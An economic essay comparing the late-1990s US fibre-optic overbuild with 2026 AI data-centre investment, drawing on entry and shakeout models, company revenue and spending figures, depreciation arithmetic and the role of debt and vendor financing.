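Suppose a market will bring in 100, after running costs, over the life of the equipment. One facility costing 40 can serve all of it. Two firms are deciding whether to build, and if both do, they will share the market equally.

| Profit to a firm | If its rival builds | If its rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| It builds | 50 − 40 = 10 | 100 − 40 = 60 |
| It stays out | 0 | 0 |

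Each firm does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build. They spend 80 on a market that one facility could have served, wasting 40, even though neither has misjudged anything. The second firm earns 50 that would otherwise have gone to the first, but it has no reason to care about the first firm's loss.

Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, called this the business-stealing effect and worked out when it leads too many firms to enter a market. In their basic case, firms pay a fixed cost to enter, sell identical products and charge more than it costs to supply one more unit. Each new firm raises total output but reduces what the others sell. With *N* firms in the market, one more adds to society's gains

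its own profit − *N* × (price − cost of one more unit) × (fall in sales at each firm)

A firm deciding whether to enter a market looks only at its own profit, so it may enter even when doing so leaves firms and consumers worse off overall. In one example, seven firms enter a market where three would be best, and 26 enter where eight would be best.

The damage is smaller than those numbers suggest, because the extra firms also push down prices and more people can afford the product. Having seven firms instead of three costs society 7.8% of what the market could have been worth. In the two-firm example, the waste of 40 assumes that customers buy no more from two firms than from one. If lower prices brought in new customers whose gains exceeded the cost of serving them by 15, the net waste would be 25. If their gains exceeded that cost by more than 40, the second facility would be worth building.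 Savings for existing customers don't reduce the waste, because the firms lose whatever those customers gain.

### Finding the limit by passing it

Business stealing wastes money, but it can't explain a crash on its own, since both firms in the example make a profit. If the second firm had expected a price war to cut their combined income below 80, it would have stayed out, so builders go bankrupt only when something turns out worse than they expected.

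Barbarino and Jovanovic (2007), in *Shakeouts and Market Crashes*, show how sensible firms can build too much capacity. In their model, nobody knows how large demand will become. Firms keep adding capacity, and as long as customers use all of it, the firms learn only that the limit of demand is higher than what they have built so far. The market crashes when capacity exceeds demand.

Their main result is that optimism can grow rationally before a crash. They assume that most new markets are duds and only a few become large, so a market that has outgrown the usual duds is increasingly likely to be one of the large ones. Suppose that out of 100 new markets, 50 never grow beyond size 1, another 15 stop at size 2 and another 7 at size 3:

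| Expansion | Markets that got this far | Markets that stop here | Chance that the expansion finds no customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From size 1 to 2 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| From size 2 to 3 | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| From size 3 to 4 | 35 | 7 | 20% |

If an expansion costs 10 and earns nothing when it fails, it has to earn 20 when it succeeds to justify a 50% risk of failure, but only 12.50 to justify a 20% risk. Each success makes the next expansion look safer, so builders accept a smaller payoff, and share prices rise. But every market has a limit, so builders are most confident just before they overshoot it. How much they lose depends on how much they have under construction at that point.

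Barbarino and Jovanovic illustrated the model by fitting it to the telecom sector from 1971 to 2001. The fit shows that the model can produce one boom and crash, but it doesn't show that telecom companies reasoned this way. Many fibre builders were also worse informed than the firms in the model, because they relied on the false traffic figures while the model's firms learn from what customers buy.

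### New carriers after 1996

In the early 1990s the United States had four large national long-distance networks, owned by AT&T, MCI, Sprint and the gas pipeline company Williams. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local phone service to competition, and national long-distance networks began to multiply the following year. Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, counted 19 by 2001. The Act was only one cause. Another was the commercial growth of the internet, which had taken off at about the same time.

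The newcomers all wanted to reach the same big cities, and they mostly followed the same highways, railways and pipelines. Williams sold its network to WorldCom in 1995 and then built another, of which it owned 17,800 miles by 2001, while WorldCom still had the old one. This looks much like the example of the two firms, with a second trench dug to compete for customers the first could have served.

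Hogendorn found, however, that many carriers entered without digging their own trenches. They swapped or leased space in another company's ducts, or unlit strands in its cables, usually for 20 years. The table separates the routes carriers owned from those they shared, but the total counts a shared trench more than once.

| | 1996 | 1998 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total route miles | 104,000 | 190,000 | 396,000 |
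| Route miles owned | 101,000 | 140,000 | 211,000 |
| Equal-sized firms that would give the same concentration, by total miles | 4.0 | 7.0 | 14.8 |
| The same, by owned miles | 3.9 | 4.7 | 8.1 |
| Industry revenue per route mile (1990 = 1) | 1.05 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Total route miles nearly quadrupled, while owned miles only doubled. Hogendorn concluded that entry was excessive through swaps and leases but not through physical building, and that the leases caused the ruinous competition. If so, much of what investors lost was not a loss to society, because a lease adds a competitor without new construction.

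This is hard to reconcile with Odlyzko's estimate that American companies spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks. Hogendorn judged the building mainly by how many owners the market ended up with and whether they seemed to be racing one another. Neither test shows that customers needed the extra trenches, and often they didn't, given how many spare strands each cable contained and how much more data WDM could send through them.

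Hogendorn found some evidence of a race. Small carriers tended to expand more in years when their rivals did, while large ones tended to hold back, which Hogendorn took as a sign that small carriers might be getting in ahead of large ones. Large carriers' restraint was clearer for owned miles than for total miles, but Hogendorn thought a race explained owned miles less well, because decisions to build them also depended on recent changes in carriers' market share. Both results rest on only about 100 observations.

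The last row of the table is evidence against a purely rational account of the boom. Revenue per route mile fell 39% between 1996 and 1998, yet carriers added another 206,000 route miles over the next three years. Companies that were learning from their customers should have slowed down. The evidence is imprecise, though, because Hogendorn had to use revenue for the whole US telecom industry, including local and mobile calls.

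### Defensive spending and duplication in AI

AI companies lose customers to each other quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed 358 AI model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text. A leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of what it lost.

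The market was growing so fast that a typical leading model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than before. But Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that a leading company would lose share at about 87% a year if it stopped releasing models while its rivals carried on. If all the companies with proprietary models stopped together, each would lose share at only about 41% a year, to open models that anyone can download. Much of each company's spending on new models therefore defends it against the others' spending. Zuckerberg's fear of being late makes sense in such a market, whether or not all the spending is worthwhile.

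The danger is somewhat smaller than it looks from OpenRouter's users, most of whom are self-selected for their willingness to switch. Large businesses that have built a model into their systems probably switch more slowly.

Several companies also pay to train models that do much the same work. A leading training run costs $100 million to $1 billion, according to a 2024 estimate that Zhang and colleagues cite. Once trained, a model can serve any number of customers if there are enough chips to run it. Training is therefore a fixed cost, like digging a trench for fibre, and each rival pays it separately. Zhang and colleagues calculate that at least three-quarters of annual spending on new versions goes to replacing abilities that competitors have made obsolete.

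The business-stealing argument applies less well to data centres. Their cost grows with the amount of computing they supply, and when one is full, a second provides computing that the first can't. A second fibre trench, by contrast, often added only capacity that the first already had to spare. Spending on training and spending on data centres are still connected, because duplicated training also uses data-centre capacity.

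Customers have gained a great deal from this rivalry. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of using a model of a given quality falls by about 70% a year, mainly because companies release better models. They rarely cut the prices of old ones. The models also aren't perfect duplicates. A leading model's share halves in nine weeks among programmers and in seven months in role-play, but doesn't decline at all in translation.

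### The risk of building too little

Competition can also leave a market with too little investment. Suppose a facility costs 40 to build and would give customers 60 worth of benefit, but its owner could collect only 35 from them. Nobody builds it, and society misses a gain of 20. Mankiw and Whinston show that this matters more when firms sell different products, because a new firm gives customers more choice but cannot charge for all of the benefit. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (2014) adds that too few firms enter whenever a newcomer increases its rivals' sales. That could apply to an AI company that discovers a new use for models, if its rivals can then sell theirs for the same purpose.

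Zhang and colleagues compared the profit that a better AI model takes from rivals with the benefit it creates that its maker can't charge for. In their main estimate, the profit taken from rivals is 0.74 times the uncharged benefit, so they conclude that AI companies invest too little in improving their models.

This estimate is less informative than it looks because its assumptions rule out finding that companies invest too much. It assumes that three companies have 27% of the market each and that open models and other alternatives have the remaining 19%. The ratio is the share held by a company's two proprietary rivals divided by the share held by all its competitors, including the alternatives, or 54/73. That is below one whenever the alternatives have any customers. A better test drops the assumption about how companies set prices and gives ratios between 0.15 and 0.89.

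All these estimates hold rivals' plans fixed, although Zhang and colleagues also simulated a race in which companies respond to one another and got the same answer. The estimates also cover only gains and losses within the market for AI models, so they leave out people such as phone buyers who pay more because AI companies have bought up the memory chips. The study gives some reason to doubt that rivalry between AI companies is mostly waste, but it can't show that they are building too few data centres.

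### How AI differs from fibre

Three companies hold 65% of the cloud market, whereas 19 national networks competed to sell long-distance capacity during the fibre overbuild. A company with a large market share has more reason to limit building, because new capacity lowers the price of what it already sells. But more companies sell AI models than build capacity on a large scale. Carpinelli and colleagues note that several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent their computing power. Like the carriers that leased fibre, they can drive down prices without owning much of the capacity they use.

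Builders also sell some computing capacity before it is finished. A signed contract is better evidence of demand than a traffic forecast, although the customer may also have overestimated demand.

Shortages of energy infrastructure and advanced chips slow every firm's expansion. Wang and Chen's *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes energy infrastructure as a binding part of AI investment. Carpinelli and colleagues write that a factory for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars and needs expertise that few companies have. In Barbarino and Jovanovic's terms, these delays should reduce the overshoot, because builders can see whether customers fill one round of data centres before they finish the next.

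Shortages also give companies a reason to hurry, since a rival can't use a grid connection or a batch of chips that someone else has already secured. The hyperscalers still plan to raise capex sharply, by up to 80% from 2025 to 2026, so they could have a lot under construction when they find the limit.

### Why the metaverse fits badly

Few companies matched Meta's spending on virtual worlds, so it had little reason to fear losing customers to rivals. In the two-firm example, a firm that builds alone makes the most money, but Meta was nearly alone and still lost tens of billions of dollars.

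The metaverse doesn't look like an overshoot after a run of successes either. Horizon Worlds never filled up, which makes it a dud in Barbarino and Jovanovic's model. Firms in that model stop expanding when they learn they have a dud, but Reality Labs' losses kept growing.

Competition may still have influenced the spending. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reports that when Zuckerberg asked Meta's teams to save about 10% in the 2026 budget, the metaverse group had to cut more because the company had not seen the "industry-wide competition" it once expected. That suggests Meta had been spending partly to stay ahead of the rivals it expected. It does face such rivals in AI, and if it still sets its budgets by what they do, it may keep spending even if customers don't come. Its capex would then be poor evidence of how much demand it sees.

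## Whether demand for AI computing will fill what is being built

Horizon Worlds never attracted the users Meta built it for, and most long-distance fibre was still unused years after companies laid it. The clearest difference between AI and both precedents is that AI data centres are full and the largest cloud companies are short of capacity. But a data centre takes two to three years to build, so companies are now deciding how much computing to have in 2028, and AI revenue will have to grow several times over to pay for it.

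### How full the data centres are

Cloud companies don't publish what share of their installed AI chip capacity is in use, so the evidence is indirect. Carpinelli and colleagues judged in January 2026 that existing AI infrastructure was "broadly at full capacity". Sean (2026), in *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud*, found that the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all short of capacity in the third quarter. By contrast, US carriers were using only 35% of their fibre strands in 2001, even by the highest estimate.

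Alderson reports in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?* that one hyperscaler still ran short of computing capacity at busy times, so people using its free services got a lot of errors.

Rental prices for GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI, also point to a shortage. They rose in November 2026, whereas bandwidth prices fell by about 65% a year during the fibre glut. In mid-October 2026, customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, an Nvidia GPU that dates from 2022, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, a chip rented day and night brings in about $24,000 a year. Actual rents were 22% below the typical advertised price of $3.53, so advertised prices are a poor guide to what owners earn.

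Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, pays more for computing it rents at short notice than for computing under contracts of several years. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that this was the main reason for the company's operating loss. When buyers pay extra for immediate use, capacity is scarce now. Sellers may charge less for long contracts because they expect the shortage to ease, but they would also accept less in return for a guaranteed customer.

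A data centre's customers have to pay enough to cover its cost. High utilisation doesn't prove that they do, because an owner can usually fill a data centre by charging less. The fibre carriers sold plenty of bandwidth at prices that bankrupted them.

### What customers are paying

| | Latest revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | 47% in one quarter |
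| OpenAI | About $10 billion in the third quarter | Nearly 50% in one quarter, then flat |
| Amazon's cloud (AWS) | $46.0 billion in the third quarter | 39% in a year |
| Microsoft's cloud (Azure) | $133 billion a year at the current rate | |
| Google Cloud | | 103% in a year |
| All cloud infrastructure | $168 billion in the third quarter | |

The cloud figures, except AWS's growth rate, come from *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). These figures include ordinary computing as well as AI. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing from cloud companies, so adding their revenue to the cloud companies' would count some money twice.

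AI companies prefer to quote a run rate, which projects recent sales over a whole year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). This gave $81 billion at the end of October, up from about $71 billion a month earlier. Four times its third-quarter revenue was $68 billion. The run rate is more up to date, but one unusually good month can inflate it.

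Growth is very fast by either measure. Morgan Stanley estimated 2024 revenue from all AI products at about $45 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc. Anthropic and OpenAI alone now have a combined revenue run rate of about $131 billion. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months. This is strong evidence of demand, and neither Horizon Worlds nor the fibre carriers had anything comparable.

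OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing, at least for now. Its revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). OpenAI had expected $70 billion or more by the end of the year, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). The news contributed to a 12% fall on 4 December in the shares of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips.

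The stall looks more like a loss of customers to rivals than a fall in demand for AI. Early testers disliked OpenAI's new model, and Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October, an increase equal to a fifth of OpenAI's total. A data centre can serve whichever company wins those customers, so its owner loses income only if the losing tenant stops paying and no other tenant replaces it.

Other evidence suggests a wider slowdown, however. AI companies charge businesses by the token, a unit of text about as long as a word. According to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), paid use of large models rose 79% from October to November while the average price per token fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%, after rising 40% in October. The average also falls when people switch to cheaper models, so the 39% doesn't measure price cuts alone.

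One month is too little to establish a trend, and spending that grows 8% a month would still be 2.5 times as high after a year. Anthropic's growth is slowing too, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the company has warned investors that its run rate will grow more slowly, possibly much more slowly. Growth of 47% a quarter can't last long, since it means growing nearly fivefold a year.

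### Orders, and customers whose suppliers fund them

Cloud companies also have large backlogs of orders. Microsoft's had reached $677 billion by November, up 73% in a year, according to *Microsoft's (NASDAQ: MSFT) $677 Billion Backlog Signals AI Ambition* (Scott, 2026). That total includes orders for services other than AI.

A few AI companies account for much of the industry's future business. By November, Anthropic had promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About half, $451.6 billion, is due by the end of 2030, an average of $108 billion a year, compared with the company's annual revenue run rate of $81 billion.

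Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors. Amazon had put $8 billion into the company by April 2026, when it promised up to $25 billion more, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. In return, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with AWS over ten years. Ehsan points out that such investments make it hard to tell how much cloud demand would exist without them.

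Amazon doesn't publish the share of AWS's revenue that comes from Anthropic, but the AI companies' accounts put an upper limit on the effect. In the third quarter, Anthropic's operating costs were $17.5 billion and OpenAI's were about $23.5 billion. The OpenAI figure is the sum of its revenue, about $10 billion, and its operating loss, $13.5 billion, as reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). If both companies had spent all of this on cloud computing, they would have accounted for 24% of the $168 billion market. Their true share must be lower, because they also have staff and other costs.

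Suppliers' money therefore can't account for most of the cloud industry's current revenue. It could account for a much larger share of the growth in AI computing, which is a smaller market. Even the $33 billion Amazon has invested or promised would cover at most a third of what Anthropic has agreed to spend with AWS. Anthropic's customers or other investors will have to provide the rest.

### How much revenue a data centre needs

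A data centre's yearly revenue has to cover depreciation, running costs and a return for the people who paid for it. As a formula,

revenue needed = cost ÷ life in years + running costs + rate of return × cost

Take $100 billion of assets that cost $20 billion a year to run, with investors who want 10%:

| $ billion a year | Assets last six years | Assets last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 16.7 | 33.3 |
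| Running costs | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Return on capital | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Revenue needed | 46.7 | 63.3 |

Halving the life of the assets raises the revenue needed by 36%. The formula slightly overstates both totals because it includes a 10% return on the original cost every year, even though depreciation gradually returns investors' money. Using equal yearly payments that earn investors exactly 10% would lower the totals to $43 billion and $60 billion.

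New chips pass this test easily at advertised prices. Carpinelli and colleagues estimated that a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs cost about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling, and about $0.2 million a year to run. Cloud companies were asking $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for an equivalent rack, so a fully rented one would pay for itself in about a year. By the formula, the rack needs to earn about $1.4 million a year if it lasts six years, and $2.2 million, a third of the lowest advertised price, if it lasts three.

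Actual revenue makes such a quick payback hard to believe for the industry as a whole. AWS's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $13 billion higher than a year earlier, or $52 billion at a yearly rate, while Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion on capex in 2026. The gap is partly because some of that spending goes on warehouses and many of the new chips weren't running yet, but large customers probably also pay far less than advertised prices.

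The test is harder to pass for the industry's total spending. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle will spend more than $700 billion in 2026, about 75% of it on AI. At the ratios in the table, that share, about $525 billion, requires $245 billion of revenue a year if the assets last six years and $332 billion if they last three. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in $131 billion, and only part of that reaches the owners of data centres.

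The comparison leaves out other AI income, such as Microsoft's sales of its own AI products and Meta's improved advertising. Revenue could also catch up quickly. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined sales grew 8% a month, they would reach about $330 billion in a year. By then, though, the companies would have another year's spending to pay for.

Bain says the industry needs $6 trillion of AI revenue by 2031. That is nearly a fifth of US GDP in 2026, although AI companies sell worldwide.

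The revenue test gives a similar total under some plausible assumptions. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model in which AI capex rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. If it rises at a steady rate, companies will spend about $6.9 trillion over the six years. If the assets last six years and the ratios in the table hold, the data centres would need $3.2 trillion of revenue in 2031. AI companies that rent the data centres have other costs, so they must charge customers more than they pay for computing. If they charge $2 for every $1 they spend on computing, they need $6.4 trillion of revenue.

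The total depends heavily on the assumptions. If customers pay $1.50 for each $1 of computing, the requirement falls to $4.8 trillion. If they pay $2 but capex stays at $765 billion a year, it is $4.3 trillion. Bain's $6 trillion is therefore best read as the amount needed if companies keep expanding. If revenue falls short early enough, they can build less and will need less, though they can't recover money they have already spent.

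Revenue would have to slightly more than double every year for five years to reach $6 trillion from the $131 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI take in now. Both companies have grown faster than that recently, but few industries have kept up such a rate for so long. Counting other companies' AI revenue would lower the required growth rate somewhat.

### Whether efficiency could do what WDM did

During the fibre boom, WDM raised capacity much faster than demand grew. AI is also becoming more efficient very quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The drop was much faster than average on one test of PhD-level science, where the cost of scoring 75% fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in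 January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

If the price falls 13-fold, people have to use 13 times as much for spending to stay level. In November, the average price of a token fell 39%. Use had to grow 64% to keep spending level, and it grew 79%.

The reason AI gets cheaper matters to the owner of a data centre. Better software gets more out of equipment already installed, as WDM did with fibre. If software alone cut the computing needed for each task 13-fold, existing chips could do 13 times as many tasks. The number of tasks would have to grow 13-fold to keep those chips fully used, and 26-fold if the owner had meanwhile doubled the number of chips.

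Better chips do the same work at a lower cost without making old chips more productive, so owners of old chips have to cut prices or replace them. The old equipment loses value even if demand is strong enough to keep every chip busy. Computing can also get cheaper because models are smaller or AI companies accept lower profits. Epoch AI's figure combines several of these causes, so it doesn't mean that each installed chip becomes 13 times as productive every year.

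St. Amant and colleagues at Microsoft used software alone to cut the number of GPUs the company needed for the same work by about half. A GPU answers many requests at once, but a request with a very long text takes up memory and holds up short ones. The team sorted requests by length into three groups and gave each group its own chips. The chips for short requests, which made up about 70% of the total, could then handle 14 times as many at once as the chips for long requests.

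The measurement covers one busy hour in one region, so the saving may be smaller elsewhere. It still shows that a data centre that seems full can have a lot of spare capacity. The fibre carriers needed new equipment at the ends of each line to use WDM, but a cloud company can install better software on all its chips at little cost, so a surplus could appear suddenly even if nobody builds anything.

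Anthropic's accounts also show sales growing much faster than the computing needed to serve customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while the cost of running its models for customers was only 2.35 times as high. This is good for Anthropic's profits, but forecasts of data centre demand based on AI companies' revenue could be far too high.

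So far people have responded to lower prices by using much more AI. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, yet its total revenue rose by $5.4 billion. New uses also need far more computing than old ones. Alderson reports that Anthropic found AI agents need about four times as many tokens as a chat, and systems of several agents need about 15 times as many.

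This differs from fibre, because users of Britain's academic network didn't fill new capacity when they got it. But it doesn't guarantee that use will keep growing fast enough. A company that moves all its programmers from chatbots to agents gets a large increase in use once, and further growth has to come from elsewhere.

### The arguments of Alderson and Cuban

Alderson's essay is one of the more detailed attempts to show that AI isn't repeating the telecom crash. He argues that fibre became exponentially more capable while growth in demand was "merely linear". In AI, chips are improving more slowly than before, and demand may grow exponentially as people start using agents. AI data centres are also full, whereas most fibre was unused.

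Alderson is wrong to describe 1990s demand as linear, and he contradicts himself by noting that internet traffic doubled roughly every year. Traffic that doubles every year is 32 times as large after five years, while traffic that grows linearly, by its original amount each year, is only six times as large. The telecom crash happened despite exponential growth, so exponential growth in AI use wouldn't rule out a crash.

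Alderson's evidence on supply is also weaker than he suggests. He finds that the energy efficiency of AI hardware still improves by about 40% a year, which compounds to more than fivefold in five years. He also treats the rising power consumption of new chips as a sign of slowing progress, but a chip that does four times the work with twice the power is more efficient. Above all, these figures leave out efficiency gains from software. Alderson accepts that a jump in efficiency is the biggest risk, but saw no sign of one when he wrote.

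Alderson's argument about timing is better. He considers a company planning its computing capacity three years ahead. If people adopt agents slowly, it will need three or four times as much as now, and if they adopt them quickly, 30 to 50 times as much. He thinks companies will prefer to build too much because they fear losing customers more than wasting money. But he expects demand to absorb any surplus within a few years, so AI builders would only have built too early.

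How long a surplus lasts depends on how far demand falls short and how fast it is growing. Suppose a company builds for 50-fold growth in demand and gets 30-fold. Its data centres are 60% full, and if demand keeps tripling each year, it will fill the rest in about six months. If the company builds for 40-fold growth and gets 3.5-fold, its data centres are 9% full. Demand growing about 50% a year would take about six years to fill them, and by then many of the chips could be out of date.

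A data centre that is 60% full can lose money. In the $100 billion example with six-year assets, revenue would fall from $47 billion to $28 billion, while depreciation and running costs would be nearly $29 billion, even if running costs fell in proportion to use. Investors would earn nothing until demand rose, and the equipment would keep ageing in the meantime.

The investor Mark Cuban, by contrast, predicted in July 2026 that "a lot of data centers will be turned into pickleball courts" (Kass, 2026, *More Tales From Nvidia*). He pointed out that Google, Meta and others were borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars when private lenders were already in difficulty.

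Borrowing makes a shortage of customers more dangerous, but it doesn't explain why there would be one. Someone who expects empty data centres has to show that demand will slow, that efficiency will improve faster than demand grows, or that companies are building for growth nobody has good reason to expect. Cuban shows none of these things in his remark, so Alderson has the stronger case about the present, despite his mistake about the 1990s. Neither has shown what will happen to data centres that haven't been built yet.

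### How much businesses get from AI

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In computing and publishing, more than 60% do. Optimists can point to the three-quarters that have yet to start. Sceptics can reply that the businesses with most to gain have probably started already and that the rest may need much less computing.

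The share of businesses using AI is a poor measure of demand for data centres. A shop that writes one advertisement a month with a chatbot counts as much as a software company whose agents run all day. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage. Revenue can therefore grow quickly even if the number of businesses using AI hardly changes, but it could also fall quickly if a few thousand heavy users cut back.

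Evidence about profits is less encouraging. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as before, and the effect could be very small. Companies can pay for AI for a year or two out of trial budgets, or because they fear falling behind their competitors. They are unlikely to pay several times as much by 2031 unless AI raises their sales or cuts their costs.

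The 37% means that much of today's spending still depends on benefits that customers expect but can't yet measure. Those expectations are part of the reason the data centres were full in 2026. AI may still be useful to the other companies, because staff may save time that their employers haven't yet turned into profit, and a business may need years to reorganise its work around a new tool.

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has more than 100 million paying users, according to Huxiu, and OpenAI's advertising run rate has risen from $2 billion to $3 billion. But the company's total run rate stayed flat, so even a very popular consumer product may not bring in enough revenue to support the planned expansion.

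### Why full data centres today don't settle 2028

Suppose a company's data centres are full today and it builds for demand that triples every year. In two years it will have nine times as much capacity. If demand only doubles each year, demand will be four times as large as it is now, and the data centres will be 44% full. The company will have been right that it needed more capacity, but it will have built more than twice what it needs.

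Today's shortage shows that demand exceeds current capacity at current prices, but not by how much or how fast demand will grow. A shortage can also exaggerate demand, because customers who fear missing out may reserve more than they need or ask several suppliers for the same capacity. Some of those orders disappear when supply improves, though binding contracts make this less likely.

Much of the computing in use today doesn't serve paying customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on running its models for customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. About 80% of the total was therefore an investment in products it hoped to sell later. Anthropic may be right to spend so much, but this demand depends on its plans and ability to raise money as well as on what customers buy now.

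OpenAI relies even more on investors. It expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it planned at the start of the year. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, OpenAI could keep spending at this rate for nearly three years. A sudden collapse in its demand is therefore unlikely in 2027, but data centres that open in 2028 will need tenants for years afterwards.

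Anthropic has made much longer commitments to its suppliers than its customers have made to it. By October it had committed to spend as much as $750 billion on computing, including leases, and it would owe much of this however little its customers used. Its customers had signed up for only about $10.8 billion of future work by June, according to Kahn, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic is offering discounts to customers who agree to minimum spending for several years.

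These commitments protect the owners of data centres for as long as Anthropic can pay, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone will need the computing. If Anthropic's customers leave for another AI company, that company may want the same data centres. But if customers need less computing because software has improved, or stop using AI for work that doesn't pay, a cloud company could have a valuable contract for chips that nobody uses.

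OpenAI's experience in the autumn shows how hard it is to forecast demand. The company can see what every customer buys, and its revenue had just grown by nearly 50% in a quarter, yet within two months it was about 20% below its own plan. Companies building for 2028 have to forecast at least a year further ahead, and they can't easily cut back once they have ordered chips and signed leases.

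## Who paid for the fibre boom and who is paying for AI

If demand for AI computing falls short, who loses money will depend on who paid for the data centres. Meta funded Reality Labs from its advertising profits, so its shareholders bore the loss. The fibre carriers had borrowed heavily, so their failures also hurt lenders and equipment makers. AI companies at first paid for most of their data centres from profits, but they have borrowed more and more since the autumn of 2025.

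### How debt spreads a loss

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre that turns out to be worth $4 billion. The loss is $6 billion however the company paid for it, but it falls on different people:

| $ billion | Company used only its profits | Company used $2 billion of profits and $8 billion of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders lose | 6 | 2 |
| Lenders lose | 0 | 4 |

The lenders lose money only if the company has nothing else to repay them with. A bank that loses $4 billion may lend less to businesses unconnected to data centres. A supplier that lent its customer the money to buy equipment loses both the loan and future orders if the customer fails.

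Debt also gives a company less time to wait for demand to catch up. Shareholders can wait years, but lenders expect regular interest, so a company with large debts can go bankrupt even if demand arrives only a few years late.

From 2020 to 2025, Reality Labs lost about twice as much as WorldCom owed when it went bankrupt in 2002, but Meta's lenders lost nothing.

### Lenders and suppliers in the fibre boom

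Carriers such as WorldCom, Global Crossing and Qwest borrowed heavily to build their networks (Thoelcke, 2026, *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom*). The newsletter post *Dark Fiber, Again* (divergentcompute, 2026) puts investment by American carriers at more than $500 billion between 1996 and 2001, "most of it borrowed". It gives no source, but the total fits Doms's figures for telecom capital spending, which imply about $457 billion for 1996 to 2000 alone. The total includes mobile networks and switches as well as fibre, and the borrowed share is harder to check.

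Falling bandwidth prices bankrupted carriers that had borrowed and could no longer pay the interest. For example, a carrier might have annual revenue of $1 billion, running costs of $400 million and interest of $300 million. Falling prices during the glut could cut its revenue by 30% a year. After one year it would take in $700 million, just enough to cover its running costs and interest. After two years it would take in $490 million, leaving $90 million after running costs to pay $300 million of interest. Without debt, it would still take in more than it spent.

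Equipment makers worsened the borrowing by lending to their own customers, a practice called vendor financing. If Lucent, the largest American maker of telecom equipment, lent a carrier $100 million and the carrier spent it on Lucent switches, Lucent could report a $100 million sale at once. But the cash had come from Lucent, and the company earned nothing from the deal unless the carrier repaid the loan.

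*Circular Financing* (Tunguz, 2025) reports that Lucent had promised its customers $8.1 billion in financing. Cisco had promised $2.4 billion and Nortel $3.1 billion, and customers still owed Nortel $1.4 billion of that. The post by divergentcompute gives roughly $15 billion for Lucent, which appears to be the same $8.1 billion adjusted for inflation.

New local phone companies could still raise billions in January 2001, but by April they could raise nothing. Tunguz counts 47 that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. One was WinStar, to which Lucent had committed $2 billion. When WinStar ran short of money, Lucent refused to lend it a final $90 million. WinStar filed for bankruptcy, and Lucent wrote off $700 million. Over 2001 and 2002, Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for bad customer loans, 43% of everything it had promised.

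Lost sales did more damage than the loans. Lucent's annual revenue fell from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002, a drop more than seven times its provisions for bad debts. Part of the drop came from divisions Lucent had spun off. Much of the rest came from carriers that stopped buying, including some that had been able to buy only because suppliers lent them the money. Cisco lent less and survived, but its shares still fell 76% in three years.

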